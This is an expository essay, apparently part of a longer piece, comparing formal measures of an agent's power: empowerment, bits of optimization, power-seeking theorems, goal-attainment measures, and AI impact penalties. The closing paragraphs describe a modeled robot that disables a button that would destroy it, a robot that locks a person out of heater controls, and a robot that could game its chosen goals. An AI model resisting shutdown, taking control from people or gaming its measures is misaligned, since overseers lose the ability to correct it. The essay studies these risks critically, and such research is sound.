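Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent itself can perceive. Turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if the agent's sensors register the hands, but not if they register only the page. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but only a neurosurgeon notices the result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The restriction makes the measure easy to apply from the agent's point of view, but it can leave out effects that matter, such as downstream pollution that a factory owner never hears about.

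*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review of the research that followed, describes a way to derive a coarse description of the world from empowerment. Suppose half of all heater valves open to the left and half to the right. An agent that can't tell which kind it faces has 0 bits of empowerment over the temperature, because either turn is equally likely to warm the room. An agent that can tell has 1 bit. The optimal context is the least detailed description of the situation that gives an agent as much empowerment as knowing everything would. In this example, it includes only which way the valve opens.

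This complements the survival proposal because it selects what an agent needs to know before it acts. In Kandemir and Çelikok's example, it would keep the distinction between states A and B, which the survival proposal discards, because the action that can lead to the reward is different in each. But it depends on which sensors were chosen for the measure.

### Without noise, every difference counts

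If each action has exactly one result, then H(S | A) = 0, and the mutual information between action and result is just the entropy of the result. The agent maximizes this by making every state it can reach equally likely, so

𝔈 = log₂(number of sensor states the agent can reach).

On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or step in any of four directions has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of one-step empowerment.

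In an isolated classical system, different actions lead to different microstates no matter how long one waits. An observer who could read microstates would therefore measure about 20 bits of empowerment for an agent that can lift its finger in a million slightly different ways, and 1 bit for an agent that can either flood a valley or leave it dry. For continuous quantities, empowerment can be infinite, because a real number with unlimited precision can store unlimited information. Salge and colleagues point out that real systems always have noise but that a simulation has "no natural noise level", so whoever builds it has to add noise.

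The precision of measurement can change which of two devices gives its user more empowerment. Suppose one heater has 11 settings a degree apart, and another has 1,000 settings a thousandth of a degree apart. With a thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree, the first heater gives 3.5 bits of empowerment and the second gives at most 1. With a thermometer that reads thousandths of a degree, the first still gives 3.5 bits, but the second gives 10.

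Recent papers make these choices explicit. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the state that an agent seeks to control, and added observation noise keeps the capacity finite. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a time horizon and a "resolution convention".

Salge and colleagues also show that empowerment stops being a useful measure when an agent has too much power. In a maze with 100 squares, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is about 6.6 bits wherever it stands and gives it no reason to prefer one position to another. The same happens if the agent's sensors record every action it has taken, because every sequence of actions then produces a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy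 of the Greek Gods" and conclude that empowerment is informative only for agents with limited senses and abilities. They left open what those limits should be.

### Bits of optimization fall with distance

Empowerment measures what an agent could bring about. Wentworth has also studied a measure of what an agent actually brings about, compared with a reference case. Suppose a marble in a box is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and someone tilts and shakes the box so that the marble ends up in one of the four lowest. This halves the number of possible slots twice, so it counts as 2 bits of optimization. In general, the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's outcome distribution from the reference distribution.

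Wentworth proved that this number can only stay the same or fall as the effects travel outward. Let M and M′ be two successive layers between the agent and its target. The agent changes the probabilities of its own outputs, but M affects M′ by the same rules as in the reference case. D(M) is the divergence at layer M, and D(M, M′) is the joint divergence of the two layers. The chain rule splits the joint divergence in two ways.

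1. D(M, M′) = D(M) + D(M′ | M). The last term is zero because the rules leading from M to M′ are the same in both cases, so D(M, M′) = D(M).
2. D(M, M′) = D(M′) + D(M | M′). The last term cannot be negative, so D(M, M′) ≥ D(M′).

Together, these give D(M) ≥ D(M′).

The theorem holds for any reference distribution, but the number of bits depends heavily on which one. The table shows this for an agent that opens the valve.

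| Reference case at step 0 | Bits at step 0 | Bits at step 10 | Bits at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open half the time | 1 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Valve open one time in 1,000 | 10 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Valve always closed | infinite | 6.5 | 2.7 |

The value in every row falls, as the theorem requires, but the measured amount of what the agent has done differs between rows. A similar question came up about a video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. If the reference is random key presses, a player can apply at most 36 million bits of optimization in an hour. Anything the player can guarantee must therefore happen with probability at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 under random play. A reader replied that the natural reference is a player who presses no keys, and in that case there is no such limit.

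Another reader imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence. The message contains few bits but could transform the world, though the sender would need more bits to specify which of many possible goals the superintelligence should pursue. Bits of optimization measure how narrowly an agent selects an outcome, regardless of how much the outcome matters, so arranging a few grains of dust exactly can take more bits than saving a city.

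### Averaging over possible goals

A different approach is to ask how useful a situation would be for many possible goals. In reinforcement learning, Alexander Turner and colleagues measure power by average optimal value, which is the best result an agent could expect from its current position, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose each possible goal gives each of the four valve-and-puff states an independent random value between 0 and 1. An agent that can choose the state outright gets 0.8 on average, which is the expected maximum of four such numbers. If the goals concern the state at step 100, the average falls to 0.60, compared with 0.5 for an agent with no influence. Average optimal value therefore also gives less weight to dissipated effects.

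Measured power also depends on how finely the goals divide the outcomes. If a valve never flips on its own and the goals distinguish only "open" from "closed", the agent gets 0.67 on average. Suppose the goals also distinguish 1,000 arrangements of the air for each valve position, with an independent random value for each, and the agent can't influence which arrangement occurs. Opening the valve then yields the average of 1,000 random numbers, and so does closing it. These two averages are nearly equal, so the agent gets only 0.505, and its measured power over the valve is almost zero even though the valve works as well as before.

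The same problem affects the claim that most goals favor gaining power, which Turner and colleagues proved for a class of decision problems. They count the ways to reassign values among outcomes. Suppose going left leads to one outcome, while going right lets the agent choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and going right is better in four of them. If the problem is suitably symmetric and the right side contains 500 copies of the options on the left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many assignments as going left.

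But suppose an agent that goes left can also put a grain of dust in any of 1,000 positions, and each position counts as a separate outcome. There are now 1,000 outcomes on the left and two on the right, so going left is better for 99.8% of the ways to assign 1,002 different values. If goals instead depend only on an outcome's color, and all the outcomes on the left are blue and both on the right are red, neither side has an advantage. Dissipation resolves part of this difficulty, because the agent can't choose where the grain ends up if wind soon scatters the dust. But if the grain stays where it is, someone still has to decide whether its position matters.

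### Comparing sets of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) investigates how much one can predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. Tarsney describes each situation by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) the agent could bring about. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function comes from a random process that favors no outcome over any other.

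In Tarsney's simplest ordering, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose it. A reliable valve therefore gives more power than an unreliable one, because someone with the reliable valve could imitate the unreliable one by sometimes setting it wrongly. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is practically certain to choose the situation that offers it. Two more orderings apply the same tests after relabeling the outcomes, so they can compare agents that control different things.

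These orderings leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proved that no ordering can rank them all and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. A case with four outcomes shows why:

- In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

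An agent that considers one outcome terrible and the other three perfect can expect a utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that considers one outcome perfect and the other three worthless can expect a utility of 1/3 in the first situation and 1/2 in the second. Which situation offers more power therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common, and treating all outcomes alike doesn't determine which is more common.

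Tarsney concludes that power-seeking arguments have more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Whether an agent can have such power also depends on which variables describe the outcomes. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if one divides outcomes finely enough. For example, a dictator who could impose any law would have near-absolute power over legislation but could not choose the path of a single air molecule.

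### The probability of getting what one wants

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the chance of attaining various goals. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For each goal g on a list, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Their individual power is

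log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than several long shots. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the result is −1 bit.

In the valve-and-puff model, this measure depends strongly on the list of goals. The table shows the measure for goals about the state at step 10, with no discount for delay, and compares it with empowerment over the same variables.

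| Goals on the list | Power to attain them | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open, valve closed | 0.97 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Puff left, puff right | −0.71 bits | 0.008 bits |
| Each of the four combinations | 0.27 bits | 0.93 bits |

(The full measure also counts goals the person has already attained, which keeps it from falling below zero.) Adding the puff to the description slightly raises empowerment but sharply lowers the power to attain goals, because every goal now requires a nearly random bit to take a particular value. This is a good reason to define goals over variables that survive. But if survival were the only criterion, the list of goals would be far too long. If it also included 1,000 ways of arranging pebbles on a beach, each of which the person could achieve with certainty, their power would rise to about 10 bits.

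Unlike empowerment, the measure can also account for human error. Suppose a robot decides how many options to offer a person who is more likely to pick the wrong one when the list is long. If the person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option, the best number to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

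### Influence that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how these two kinds of measure are related. A person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and an observer watches the sequence of states ξ that results from pursuing it. The central quantity is goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal G and ξ. The result is a chain of inequalities:

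B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ 𝔈.

B is a lower bound on the information that ξ must contain about G, and it rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, and no sequence satisfies two goals, an observer can usually guess the goal from the resulting sequence. Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the remaining uncertainty, then gives the bound.

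I(A→ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the states, a version of mutual information for cases where later actions respond to earlier states. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the states can't contain more information about the goal than the actions transmit to them. Empowerment is the maximum of this directed information over every possible way of acting, so it is at least as large as I(A→ξ).

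The inequalities don't hold in reverse. In one example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. Under the first policy, a robot blocks the way to the rooms but lets the person flip any one of seven switches at each step, or wait. With eight choices at each of three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of attaining any goal. Under the second policy, the robot opens the way to the rooms and freezes the switches. The person can now enter one of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter, which makes 13 possible histories and only 3.7 bits, but they can attain any of their goals with certainty. With more switches and more steps, the first policy's lead in empowerment grows without limit.

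The result is the same if only the final state counts. The person can still reach 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits), but only five locations (the four rooms and the starting point, or 2.3 bits). Nobody in the example cares about the switches, but the person controls them perfectly and they stay where they are left, so requiring effects to last doesn't change the result either.

Goal revelation can stay high even when people never get what they want. Suppose an interface has two buttons, one for each goal, and each works 90% of the time. When a button fails, the result is the same for both. The result then gives an observer 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If someone swaps the wiring, each button delivers the other goal when it works. The result still reveals 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they wanted, and the floor B drops from 0.53 bits to zero. An assistant that maximized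 goal revelation would have no reason to repair the wiring.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 58% of environments, and the state with the most revelation also had the highest floor in 42%. Unrelated measures would agree on the best state in only 2% of environments, so these are closely related. Even when they disagreed, the best state on one measure usually ranked near the top on the next.

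This agreement is reassuring only for similar environments. Every outcome was a possible goal, so no switches were useless, and there was also no faulty wiring. In a richer world, most variables someone could control have little to do with what people want, so the switch example may be closer to the usual case. The positive guarantees start from the probability of attaining goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a different list of goals would give different numbers.

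### Penalties for changing the world

Designers of AI systems face the same choice of variables when they try to limit side effects. An impact measure penalizes a system for changing the world more than its task requires, usually by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

A penalty on any difference in state would be useless because of butterfly effects. Suppose an evaluator compares a history in which the agent sends the puff right with one in which it sends the puff left, with all random events the same in both. The two puffs will point in opposite directions forever, so the penalty never shrinks. In a real room, chaos also spreads the difference to nearly every air molecule, whether the agent waved a hand or started a fire. Comparing probabilities works better, because the difference in probabilities soon nearly disappears for the puff but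 lasts much longer for the valve.

For complete microstates, however, even a comparison of probabilities fails, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein use a long list of coarse variables. A disaster would probably disturb many of these variables, so a large effect would be hard to miss. But a system good at finding loopholes might do harm that barely changes any of them. The variables also need weights because, as in Naiff and Goel's example of the planets' orbits, the largest physical change isn't always the worst. And a penalty based only on the size of a change is the same for a cure for a disease as for an equally large harm, so designers have to make an exception for the changes they want.

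Other measures penalize a loss of options. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure based on which states remain reachable. Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, is based on how well an agent could still pursue a set of other goals. Reachability has the same problem as before if the states are microstates, because nobody can return every air molecule to its earlier position after waving a hand.

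Attainable goals deal with this better. Suppose one goal on the list is for the puff to point right at step 100, and the agent can set the bits only now. Its chance of success is practically 50% whatever it does, so sending the puff either way incurs almost no penalty. If the agent instead welds the valve shut, its chance of having the valve open at step 100 falls from 91% to zero, and the penalty is large. The designers don't have to specify that the puff doesn't matter, but they do have to choose the goals. If the list includes keeping a certain boulder free of scratches, one scratch incurs at least as large a penalty as welding the valve shut.

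Heitzig and Potham point out that both measures are based on what the agent can achieve, not on what the people around it can. If a robot locks a person out of the heater controls and keeps the key, it incurs no penalty because it can still achieve everything it could before, but the person can no longer control the heating. They would instead have the robot protect people's power to attain their goals, with extra weight on those with the least power.

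In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the robot usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. Whether that protects the person or the robot depends on whether the model is right about what the person could achieve without the robot. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of the whole approach, including how finely the robot's model divides the world and which goals it considers, since a convenient choice of either could lead to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing people's measured power could game the choice of goals.
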